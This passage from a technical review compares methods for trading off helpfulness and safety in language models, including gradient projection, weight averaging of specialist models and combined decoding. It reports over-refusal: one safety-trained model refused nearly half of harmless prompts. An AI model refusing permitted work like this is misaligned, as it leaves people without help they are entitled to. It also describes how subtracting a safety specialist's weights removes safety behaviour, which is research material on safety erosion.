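OGPSA reduces the loss of general ability from safety training but does not eliminate it. Llama scored 57.7% on IFEval with OGPSA and 43.3% with standard training, but its safety score on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, was 94.5% instead of 99.9%. Qwen 2.5 7B's IFEval score fell from 64.3% to 51.9% with standard training but only to 64.0% with OGPSA, with no loss on StrongReject. However, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell further with OGPSA (from 73.5% to 70.6%) than with standard training (to 72.1%). In a separate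 comparison of supervised training, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for the standard method and just over 4 hours for mixing in general data.

The individual scores are more informative than the team's overall figure, which averages the percentage changes on ten tests. One of these is SimpleQA, whose factual questions these models almost never answer correctly. For Llama, the average gain was 33.0% with OGPSA and 19.7% with standard training, but OGPSA's lead comes entirely from SimpleQA, where it scored 3.3% and standard training scored 0.3%. On the other nine tests, standard training had the higher average gain.

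Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, restrict training to a few words:

1. Compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding the difference to a copy of the model turns it into a "teacher" that refuses almost everything.
2. Find the 50 tokens that this change most consistently makes more likely, such as "Sorry" and "illegal".
3. Have the original model answer 100 harmful prompts, and train it to match the teacher's probabilities for those 50 tokens only.

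At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token, average ability on five tests changed by less than one point after retraining in each of four models. At temperature 1, where the model samples from its full distribution, Llama 3.2 3B's average fell from 60.1% to 55.6%, and its score on the MATH test dropped from 35.4% to 23.8%. The win rate on AlpacaEval, the test closest to measuring helpfulness, fell by one to two points in all four models.

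With the restriction to 50 tokens, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 44.9% on mathematics and programming at temperature 0, compared with 41.1% without it. But these models had little room to become safer. They complied with only 3–5% of harmful prompts before training and 1–4% afterwards, whereas s1.1 started at 60%. SafeSteer also needs a model that is already able to refuse, so the small loss of capability here is weak evidence about models that need a large correction.

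### Rewarding the model for reasoning about safety

SAVeR² made much larger corrections. It uses reinforcement learning with four safety rewards, which the model earns by assessing the request's safety in its reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both reasoning and answer, making the two agree, and offering useful advice when it refuses. Sun, Liu and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, although GPT-4o assigns them using guidelines written for each prompt. Training also includes mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

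SAVeR² applies the same kind of projection as OGPSA, but only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict. When they agree, it leaves the safety gradient unchanged, whereas OGPSA would remove the part that helps both goals.

Retraining raised the average safety score of a 7B DeepSeek model from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Ability rose by 1.5 points in a 1.5B model and 0.5 points in a 14B model. The 671B model's MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The average loss of ability is therefore close to zero, though the 7B model lost six points on one programming test. The projection explains only part of this result. Without it, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 1.2 points lower on that programming test.

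Over-refusal is a major drawback of retraining with SAVeR². The original 7B model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that sound risky. After SAVeR², it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% when the team added harmless prompts to the training and rewarded the model for answering them. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version trained without these harmless prompts, so the near-zero loss in reasoning seems to come from the model that refuses almost half of such requests.

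### Does safety survive later training?

Developers often train a model further after making it safe, for instance to teach it a new task. Plaut studied this in agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a file system. The tests came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 simulated tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but does not give the new dose. A safe agent would check the dose or ask the user, but Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record.

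A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut then used DPO with LoRA to train four models for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, or for the average of both. To measure how much safety survived later helpfulness training, he calculated

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

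Models trained for safety and then helpfulness kept an average of 84% of the safety gain. For example, if safety training alone gave a safety score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, a model trained on both in that order would score 2.34. In the reverse order, models kept an average of only 11% or 4% of the helpfulness gain, depending on the strength of the KL penalty.

Safety lasted, but improving it still reduced helpfulness. Across all training configurations, a straight line fitted to the changes in safety and helpfulness sloped downwards, with an R² of 0.77. Training on the average of the two scores produced another point on the same line. No run scored high on both, although an agent can earn full marks on both by gathering information before acting. The training data included examples from GPT-5.1, which one judge gave average scores of 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for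 safety.

The rule for selecting training pairs may explain why the combined training failed. Plaut kept a pair only if the average scores of its two responses differed by at least 2. In his list of typical scores, a careful and complete answer gets 3 for both safety and helpfulness, an average of 3. A total refusal gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5. Completing the task unsafely averages 1.5 to 2. Both are less than 2 points below the careful answer, so the rule would usually exclude the comparisons that teach an agent to prefer it. Plaut notes that this dataset was also much smaller than the others and may have been insufficient.

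### Harmless training that erodes safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about later training. They approximate the loss of safety after a small change Δ in the weights as

loss ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

The matrix F describes how strongly a change in each direction alters the model's safe responses. The argument is that F is large in only a few directions. Training on an unrelated subject, such as mathematics, may at first move the weights at right angles to these directions and so appear harmless. But the gradient changes as the weights move. If it turns towards the sensitive directions, the drift along them grows with the square of training time. The loss grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16.

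This result is conditional and concerns early training. Springer and colleagues found that F is indeed large in only a few directions, but measuring how the gradient turns in a real model required too much computation. A result from OGPSA is consistent with their account. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues calculated the reference directions once and never updated them, most of the protection for factual accuracy disappeared, which suggests that the important directions shift during training.

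Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two chat models on harmless data and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate their responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
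| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Fine-tuning on just a hundred mathematics problems made Qwen3 much more harmful. Llama was far more robust, and fine-tuning it with LoRA on two of the three datasets did not make it more harmful. The team's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is therefore too strong.

### Explaining the disagreement

LoRA, which Plaut used throughout, may partly explain why safety lasted in his agents, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, LoRA protected Llama, but Qwen3 lost about as much safety with LoRA as with full training.

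DPO also penalises moving away from its starting model, which in Plaut's second stage was the safety-trained one. But safety was much less durable when Huang, Lin and colleagues, who developed MORA, also used standard DPO on a chat model. Applying Plaut's formula to their harmless rates gives a persistence of 44%, about half his figure.

A more likely cause is that safety means different things in the two settings. In the chat experiments, a safe model refuses harmful requests, and training it to be more helpful can directly reward complying with them. In ToolEmu, most requests are legitimate, and safety means checking before acting. An agent that looks up the right dose is both safer and more useful, so helpfulness training is less likely to remove the habit. Plaut also suspects that safety persists because it overlaps with helpfulness in this way. His two training stages also used the same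 tasks, whereas Springer and colleagues trained on material unrelated to safety, with no examples to maintain the old behaviour.

Another possibility is that Plaut's helpfulness training was weak. Most of his models already scored above 2.2 out of 3 for helpfulness before he trained them, so they had little room to improve. If the second stage of training changed the models little, it would have preserved almost anything they learned in the first. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out.

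The two studies also measure changes in safety from different baselines. Plaut's formula uses the level after helpfulness training alone, while Springer and colleagues use the original model. Measured against the original model, Plaut's agents lost some safety too. To find out whether careful action is more durable than refusal, researchers could fine-tune his safety-trained agents on the mathematics problems, then test them on both ToolEmu and openly harmful requests. For now, developers have to repeat their safety tests after any further training. If safety has dropped, they must retrain the model or try to repair it by averaging its weights with those of a safer one.

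## Averaging the weights of specialist models

Weight averaging is used to repair damaged models and to avoid a new training run for every preference weighting. For the second purpose, the developer trains one specialist for helpfulness and one for safety, then mixes their parameters in whatever proportion a user needs. The result is a single model the same size as each specialist, so it takes no more compute to run.

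### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced this method for models trained with reinforcement learning on different rewards. The name comes from "model soups", averages of several models trained with different settings. The method has three steps:

1. Make one copy of the same starting model for each goal, and train each copy on that goal's reward alone.
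2. Average the specialists' weights with the formula θ = Σ λ_i θ_i. Here θ_i is the list of all the parameters of specialist i, and the mixing coefficients λ_i are zero or more and add up to 1.
3. Choose the coefficients afterwards. Try several mixtures on a small set of validation prompts and keep the one whose responses best suit the user.

If a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.10 in the safety specialist, coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.24 in the averaged model. Every other parameter is calculated the same way. Changing the coefficients requires no further training, so two training runs are enough for any number of mixtures.

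Rame and colleagues compared this with retraining on a weighted sum of rewards. They trained the 7B version of LLaMA, an early Meta model, to write summaries, using one reward model that scored completeness and another that scored factual accuracy. They compared the resulting Pareto fronts by hypervolume, which here is the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and weighted-sum training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging was therefore about 8% worse on news articles and 1% better on Reddit posts, with far less training.

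That is a good result for a method that takes so little computation, but it concerns summaries, whose completeness and accuracy conflict much less than helpfulness and safety can. Rame and colleagues also trained chat assistants, using several reward models that all judged whether an answer was adequate. Their test closest to a safety trade-off used a simulated humanoid. One specialist learned to move fast regardless of anything else, and the other learned to avoid large, abrupt actions. Training once on an equal mixture of the two rewards worked slightly better than averaging the specialists' weights.

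### Linear mode connectivity

It is surprising that averaging works at all, because a network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, and the midpoint between two good networks could easily be a bad one. The usual explanation is linear mode connectivity. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines two models as linearly connected if the loss on the straight line between their weights never rises noticeably above the loss of the worse model. Any rise above that level is called a loss barrier.

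Rewarded soups need a stronger condition. For every goal k, the mixture's reward must be at least the weighted average of the specialists' rewards:

R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i)

If the two specialists score 2 and 0 on helpfulness, this condition requires an equal mixture to score at least 1, while Song and Zheng's definition would accept any score down to 0. The stronger condition is a sensible minimum because a developer could average 1 without merging, by sending each request to a randomly chosen specialist.

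A shared starting model helps in two ways. First, it keeps the specialists close together. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds L, then

loss of the average ≤ average of the two losses + (L/8) · |θ₁ − θ₂|²

Halving the distance between the models cuts the largest possible penalty to a quarter. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the penalty should be small.

Second, starting from the same model keeps the networks' internal units in the same order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A layer with only ten units has 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and two networks trained from scratch will almost never end up with the same one. Averaging their weights would combine units that do unrelated jobs. Copies of one model begin with the same ordering, and fine-tuning normally preserves it.

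A particular pair of specialists may still average poorly. Rame and colleagues call linear mode connectivity a working hypothesis, and their proof that it approximately holds covers only a simplified case where the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights.

### When averaging fails

Averaging the weights of two models can produce a worse model even when the two behave identically. An attention layer computes how much each token affects the others by multiplying a query by a key. In a simplified layer with one query weight and one key weight, setting both weights to 1 gives the same product as setting both to −1, so the two layers behave identically. But averaging them sets both weights to 0, and the resulting layer gives every token equal attention, regardless of relevance.

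Shi and colleagues averaged the weights of two specialists based on T5-large, a small language model, and this worked well at first. They then reversed the signs of the query and key weights in the last two layers of one specialist. This did not change the specialist's behaviour, but it made the averaged models noticeably worse. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to reverse signs like this, but the test shows that the result of averaging depends on how each network represents what it has learned, as well as on how good the specialists are.

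Shi and colleagues also proved that even if every specialist is the best possible policy for its own goal, there may be no λ for which their weighted average is the best policy for a given combination of goals.

The proof uses a tiny network with three possible answers and three goals, each of which gives one point to a different answer. The network multiplies the weights of its two layers, so averaging squares each specialist's coefficient. A specialist with a coefficient of 2/3 has an effect of only 4/9, and one with a coefficient of 1/3 has an effect of 1/9. For goals weighted 0, 1/3 and 2/3, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer equally often, the best policy chooses the three answers 23%, 32% and 45% of the time. Averaging the specialists with matching coefficients gives 27%, 30% and 42%.

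The loss from averaging is small here, though the theorem does not quantify it. With the best λ, the averaged network still achieves about 88% of the possible improvement over the reference model.

The loss can be larger when one goal is more sensitive than the other to some of the weights. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

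r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first specialist ends up at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), where each gets the maximum reward of zero. The table shows the results when both goals count equally.

| Model | (x, y) | r₁ | r₂ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the specialists | (2, 0) | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| Best possible mixture of the specialists | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
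| Best possible model | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |

The equal average does badly because the second reward falls four times as fast as the first when y is wrong, and equal weights don't adjust for that. Choosing λ on validation prompts, as Rame and colleagues recommend, would recover about 70% of the loss. No choice of λ can recover the rest, because the best model is not on the line between the specialists.

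Measurements on real assistants show a similar problem. Shi and colleagues trained three Llama 2 7B specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and scored their mixtures with reward models. The table compares two of these mixtures with the scores from choosing between the specialists at random.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
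| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| Random choice, equal weights | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Averaged weights, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Random choice, 60/20/20 | 0.96 | −0.28 | 0.19 |
| Averaged weights, 60/20/20 | 1.34 | −0.55 | 0.05 |

Both mixtures were more helpful than a random choice but less harmless and less humorous, so the condition behind rewarded soups did not hold for two of the three goals. Harmlessness was below that of a random choice in seven of the ten mixtures tested. The weighted total was still usually as good as a random choice or better, such as 0.70 compared with 0.56 at 60/20/20. Averaging was useful, but it favoured helpfulness more than expected from the coefficients, so a developer who relied on them would get a less safe model than intended.

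### Training specialists on mixed rewards

If pure specialists are too far apart to average well, a developer can train less specialised models. Bone Soup, proposed by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, gives each model a main goal with weight β and divides the remaining weight among the other goals. With two goals and β = 0.6, one model trains on a 60/40 mixture of the rewards and the other on a 40/60 mixture.

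In the example with two parameters, these models end up at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average, (2, −0.58), has an average reward of −2.60, the same as the best possible model to two decimal places. The models are closer together, and both already reflect the second goal's greater sensitivity to y.

The mixing coefficients no longer equal the user's preference weighting, because each model already reflects a mixture. With two goals, the coefficient of the model that favours helpfulness is

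λ = (w − (1 − β)) / (2β − 1)

where w is the desired weight on helpfulness. For example, with β = 0.7 and w = 0.6, λ is 0.75. The mixture is then three quarters of the 70/30 model and one quarter of the 30/70 model, which works out at 60/40. If the user wants a weight of 0.9, however, λ is 1.5 and the other coefficient is −0.5. The developer then has to go beyond the trained models instead of mixing them, and nothing in the argument for averaging covers that.

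In the team's test on Llama 2 7B, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the goals, Bone Soup reached a hypervolume of 1.24, compared with 1.06 for rewarded soups. Hypervolume here is the area that the front covers, so higher is better. On the team's measure of how well the mixtures followed the requested weighting, Bone Soup scored 1.00 and rewarded soups scored 0.84.

Some of the improvement may come from a step after averaging, in which Bone Soup moves the weights further from the starting model by 10–50% of the distance they have already moved. This strengthens the effects of training and might help ordinary rewarded soups too. Xie and colleagues also used reward models and GPT-4, rather than human judges, to evaluate the results.

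### Filtering the training data

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, leave the goals separate and remove training examples on which they conflict. For each preference pair, one reward model measures how much more helpful the preferred response is, and another measures how much more harmless it is. The team puts both differences, g_help and g_safe, on a common scale and calculates

consistency = (g_help + g_safe) / (√2 · √(g_help² + g_safe²))

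A preferred response that scores one point higher than the rejected one on both helpfulness and harmlessness gets a consistency of 1. If it scores one point higher on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness, it gets 0.71. If it gains a point on helpfulness but loses one on harmlessness, it gets 0. With a threshold of 0.7, nearly all the pairs that remain have a preferred response that is at least as good as the rejected one on both goals. The team then trains one specialist on each filtered dataset with DPO and averages their weights.

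The table shows reward-model scores for Llama 2 7B trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Plain merging of the two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness specialist, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness specialist, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
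| VC-Soup (filtering and merging) | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Plain merging worked much better here than choosing randomly between the specialists. It scored 1.62 on helpfulness, while a random choice with the same harmlessness score would score about −0.40. VC-Soup did better than plain merging on both goals.

Filtering alone produced much of that improvement. The helpfulness specialist trained on filtered data beat the plain merge on both goals. Merging it with the other filtered specialist raised harmlessness by another 0.45 points and helpfulness by 0.10.

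Xu and colleagues attribute the success to compatible changes in the weights, and the filtered specialists' weights were closer together and had moved in more similar directions. But this would also happen if the two filtered datasets taught nearly the same thing. Training on fewer examples may also have produced smaller changes. Stricter filtering also shortened the Pareto front, which leaves users less choice between helpfulness and safety.

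The filter may also remove some of the most important safety examples, because it will tend to discard pairs about openly harmful requests, where helpfulness and safety usually conflict. Average scores on 200 test prompts do not show whether the model still refuses such requests reliably.

Plain merging did worse when Xu and colleagues added a third specialist for honesty. The merged model scored 1.28 on helpfulness, −1.38 on harmlessness and 0.68 on honesty. The honesty specialist alone scored higher on all three (1.46, −0.85 and 3.80), so merging it with the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists lowered even its helpfulness and harmlessness scores. VC-Soup scored higher than both models on all three measures (2.62, 0.11 and 4.44).

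### Task vectors

Other refinements leave the training alone and edit the specialists' changes before combining them. A task vector is the difference between a specialist's weights and those of the starting model, V_i = θ_i − θ_0. A rewarded soup is the starting model plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

θ = θ_0 + Σ λ_i V_i

Writing it this way lets us look for changes that are unnecessary or that cancel each other out. TIES, for example, first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each parameter, it then compares the total size of the increases with that of the decreases and averages only the changes on the larger side. If three specialists change a parameter by +0.50, −0.20 and +0.01, plain averaging gives +0.10. TIES drops the +0.01 and the −0.20 and keeps +0.50.

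This works well when the −0.20 is an accident of training. But if it comes from the safety specialist and matters for refusing harmful requests, TIES still removes it. The method therefore resolves conflicts between the goals one parameter at a time, usually in favor of the specialist with the larger changes.

DARE randomly removes some of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights and scales up the rest to compensate. For instance, it can drop 90% of the changes and multiply the remaining 10% by ten, which leaves the expected total the same. This is meant to help because many of the changes are redundant, and two sparse task vectors are less likely to change the same parameter.

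Singular-value methods look for structure across a whole weight matrix instead of one parameter at a time. A singular value decomposition rewrites the change to a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

V = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern detects one direction in the layer's input (v) and adds one direction to its output (u), and the singular value σ is the pattern's strength. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, the first pattern alone accounts for 91% of the squared size of the change. A merging method can keep only the strongest patterns from each specialist. It can also adjust patterns from different specialists so that they overlap less. Whether this protects safety depends on whether the strong patterns produce the safe behavior, and a weak pattern can still matter for a rare but dangerous request.

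*Pareto Merging* (Chen and Kwok, 2024) compares several merging methods on eight image classifiers built from the same vision model. Before merging, the classifiers had an average accuracy of 90.5%. Plain averaging reduced it to 65.8%. Adding the task vectors with a common scaling factor gave 69.1%, DARE gave 68.9% and TIES gave 72.4%. AdaMerging, which uses unlabelled images to find a good weight for each task vector, reached 80.1%. Finding good weights for the task vectors therefore helped more than removing some of their changes, as DARE and TIES do. These classifiers had unrelated tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and textures, so the results are weak evidence of how merging handles two goals that conflict on the same request.

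Pareto Merging itself addresses the cost of storage. To produce any mixture on demand, a developer using rewarded soups has to keep every specialist. Two copies of the vision model have 226.7 million parameters in total. Chen and Kwok instead store one merged model and a small addition that changes with the user's preferences:

θ(w) = θ_merged + Σ w_k M_k

The matrices M_k share most of their parameters, so together they have only 114.0 million. Each training step uses a random preference weighting and adjusts the matrices to suit it. With AdaMerging as the base, training took 0.28 GPU-hours for two classifiers. With all eight classifiers and equal weights, the method raised average accuracy from 80.1% to 84.9%.

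Chen and Kwok did not test their method on language models. Its training on unlabelled images rewards confident predictions, but confidence is a poor measure of whether an answer is helpful or safe. A version for chat assistants would need to train with reward and cost models instead. It might also save less storage, because specialists trained with LoRA already share most of their weights.

### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

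Averaging can also repair a model that has become less safe through training on a new task. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average the model's weights from before and after the fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_before + λ · θ_after

Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model undoes part of the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model gets a weight of λ = 0.6, every parameter keeps 60% of its change. The developer needs no safety data, which is useful because companies rarely publish the data they used to make the original model safe.

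Partly reversing fine-tuning can recover much of the lost safety while keeping most of the gain on the new task, as a rough calculation shows. In the approximation by Springer and colleagues, the loss of safety grows with the square of the change in the weights, so keeping 60% of the change causes only 36% of the loss. Performance on the new task usually levels off as training ends. If it follows a quadratic curve that peaks at the fine-tuned model, the merged model keeps 84% of the gain. Real models will not follow these curves exactly, but the reasoning holds whenever the last part of the change adds little to task performance but greatly reduces safety.

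The team tested three chat models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each one separately for reasoning, medical advice, programming and using software tools, and repeated every run three times. Then they gave the models harmful instructions from two benchmarks, one with 520 prompts and the other with 330, and used a classifier to identify harmful answers.

Fine-tuning increased the share of harmful answers in every case, although the training data was harmless. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods for limiting overfitting, helped only slightly. Averaging often brought the share of harmful answers close to its original level while keeping most or all of the improvement on the new task. It also reduced the damage in other sizes of Qwen and Gemma, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Llama 3 had also become worse at following precise instructions, and averaging restored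 much of that ability.

The team chose λ by performance on the new task alone, so the gain in safety does not come from tuning the method on the safety tests. A developer who did measure safety could choose a better balance between safety and task performance. However, dropout and weight decay are weak baselines. Shorter training or a lower learning rate would also keep the weights closer to the original, and comparing averaging with those would show whether it has any special advantage.

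Farn and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of the recovered safety may come with unnecessary refusals. They also tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Averaging with the original model can at best restore that model's level of safety, and it brings back any unsafe behaviour or bias that model showed.

### Practical limits and risks

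Weight averaging works only for models with the same architecture, because every parameter needs a counterpart. A developer cannot average a Llama model with a Qwen model, or a 7B model with a 70B one. The models must also have been trained from the same starting weights. These requirements rule out many combinations of published models. A developer can still combine the models' predictions, but must then run every model for each answer.

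The coefficients also give only approximate control. In the VC-Soup experiments, raising the helpfulness coefficient predictably increased helpfulness and reduced harmlessness. But the size of the effect was not predictable in the three-goal test by Shi and colleagues, where a harmlessness coefficient of 0.2 left the model less harmless than a random choice would have. Developers therefore have to measure each mixture they plan to use. If users can set λ freely, the developer cannot test every setting, and good results at 0.4 and 0.6 do not guarantee a safe model at 0.5.

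Coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1 are riskier. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness specialist a coefficient of 2 and a safety specialist a coefficient of −1, which subtracts what the safety specialist learned. The merged model answered a question about how to burn down a house. With coefficients of 3 and −2, it only repeated the word "Start".

Rewarded soups also require the developer to create an unsafe model. The helpfulness specialist in the VC-Soup experiments scored −2.56 on harmlessness, far below the starting model's −0.52. Anyone who obtains that specialist can use it without the safety specialist. A developer who wants to let users mix the models should therefore keep the separate weights private and offer only tested mixtures. Specialists from other developers may perform well on their own tasks but have lost their safety training, and including them in the average can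 make the merged model less safe.

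## Combining the predictions of several models

A developer who has a helpfulness specialist and a safety specialist can combine their predictions without changing their weights. Shi and colleagues call their version of this multi-objective decoding (MOD). Both specialists process the same prompt and partial answer, and a program merges their predictions to choose each token. The developer can change how much each specialist's predictions count from one answer to the next without any training, and the specialists can differ in size.

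### The MOD rule

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. It then turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token is about 2.7 times as probable as another whose logit is one point lower.

MOD repeats these steps until the answer is complete:

1. Run every specialist on the prompt and the text so far.
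2. Multiply each specialist's logits by that specialist's weight.
3. Add up the weighted logits for each token and append the token with the highest total.

Suppose the helpfulness specialist gives "Sure" a logit of 3 and "Sorry" a logit of 1, while the safety specialist gives them 0 and 2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, "Sure" gets 2.1 and "Sorry" gets 1.3. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, "Sure" gets 1.2 and "Sorry" gets 1.6, so the answer begins with "Sorry".

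Adding weighted logits has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results:

π_MOD = π_help^w · π_safe^(1−w) / constant

MOD and weight averaging usually give the same results when the specialists differ only in their last layer. In most language models, that layer computes the logits as a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights also averages the logits. When the specialists differ in earlier layers, the two methods give different results because those differences pass through nonlinear steps.

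### Why multiplying works

The rule follows from the exact solution to the standard training objective. If each specialist is the best possible policy for its own reward R_i, then

π_i = π_ref · exp(R_i/β) / Z_i

For the helpfulness specialist R is the reward r, and for the safety specialist it is the cost with its sign reversed, −c. Raising the two policies to their weights and multiplying gives

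π_help^w · π_safe^(1−w) = π_ref · exp((w · r − (1 − w) · c)/β) / constant

The reference model appears only once because the weights add up to one. The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards.

The cleaning example confirms this. Answer A refuses, B explains the danger and C adds the recipe. The table uses β = 1 and equal weights.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Expected cost |
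|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.74 | 1.57 |
| Safety specialist | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Weighted product | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.90 |

The product matches the policy that training on 0.5r − 0.5c would produce. Averaging the probabilities is equivalent to picking one specialist at random for each answer. In this example, averaging is as helpful as the product but has a higher expected cost. The product gives more probability to B, the only answer that neither specialist considers unlikely.

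### When the guarantee fails

The derivation assumes that both specialists started from the same reference model and were trained with the same β. If the safety specialist was trained with half the other's β, the effective weight on safety is twice the assigned weight.

Combining the predictions also depends on the KL penalty. Without one, the helpfulness specialist would always answer C and the safety specialist never would, so the product of their probabilities would be zero for every answer. Shi and colleagues proved that without a suitable penalty, no method can reliably find the best compromise from the specialists' predictions alone. Each specialist would put all its probability on its top answer, leaving no information about how good the other answers are.

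Real specialists are never optimal policies, so Shi and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the resulting loss. This limit is proportional to the largest error in the log-probability that any specialist assigns to a response, and the multiplier grows exponentially with the specialists' distance from the reference model.

This bound is too loose to be very useful in practice. In the cleaning example the multiplier is about 3, so log-probability errors of 0.1 could lower the training objective by up to about 0.3, while the best possible policy beats the reference model by only 0.03 on that objective. The actual drop would normally be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Errors also add up over the tokens of a long response, which makes the bound even looser.

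Another problem is that the derivation applies to whole responses, while MOD chooses one token at a time. Suppose B and C both begin with "Never mix" and differ only later. Both specialists then give "Never mix" a high probability, although the helpfulness specialist usually continues with C and the safety specialist with B. MOD treats this as agreement. Sampling this way gives the three answers probabilities of 0.13, 0.43 and 0.44 instead of 0.17, 0.41 and 0.42, and the expected cost rises from 0.84 to 0.87.

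The difference can be much larger in a real model. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, multiplied GPT-2's predictions for the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The token-by-token product gave too much probability to vague endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Across the 200 endings they generated, the probabilities from a prompt that asked for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.958 with the product of whole-response probabilities, but only 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

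MOD also picks the top token instead of sampling, so a small change in the weights can abruptly change its response. In the cleaning example, C is slightly more probable than B at equal weights, so MOD would always give the recipe, but lowering the weight on helpfulness to 0.49 would make it always give B. This change happens at different weights for different prompts, so average scores over many prompts can still change smoothly.

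Shi and colleagues use another theorem to justify picking the top response. Among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold, the one with the highest product is the most probable under the reference model. However, the threshold in their proof is the reward of the chosen response, so the theorem does not guarantee a high reward and is consistent with always choosing C.

MOD can work even when its assumptions clearly do not hold. Shi and colleagues combined a 7B coding model with two 13B chat models, one of them trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With weights of 0.75 on the coding model, 0.10 on the chat model trained on Anthropic's data and 0.15 on the other, the combination solved 45.1% of a set of programming problems and produced toxic text 0.6% of the time. The coding model alone solved 41.7% of the problems and produced toxic text 5% of the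 time. But with roughly equal weights, the combination solved only 22.0% of the problems, fewer than any of the three models solved alone.

### Getting closer to the product of whole responses

Chan and colleagues reduce the error from combining models token by token with sequential Monte Carlo, which builds several partial answers at once. Each partial answer has a weight that corrects for the difference between the token-by-token rule and the product of the models' probabilities for whole responses. When a few partial answers hold most of the weight, the program copies those and drops others. With enough partial answers, the results approach the true product.

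In one test, Phi-4, a 14B model, sorted lists of words using two different prompts. The better prompt gave 26.2% accuracy, and multiplying the two prompts' predictions token by token gave the same result. Sequential Monte Carlo with ten partial answers reached 28.5%. The gain is modest, and the margins of error for the two methods overlap slightly.

The team also tried taking the smallest probability that any model gives a response, which worked best overall. This rule is relevant to safety because a response cannot become common unless every specialist gives it a reasonable probability. In the cleaning example, the rule gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.52 and 0.36, making B the most common answer. The expected cost falls to 0.71, and the average helpfulness is 1.23. But the rule has no weights to adjust, and Chan and colleagues did not test it on conversations or safety.

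### Small models that steer a large one

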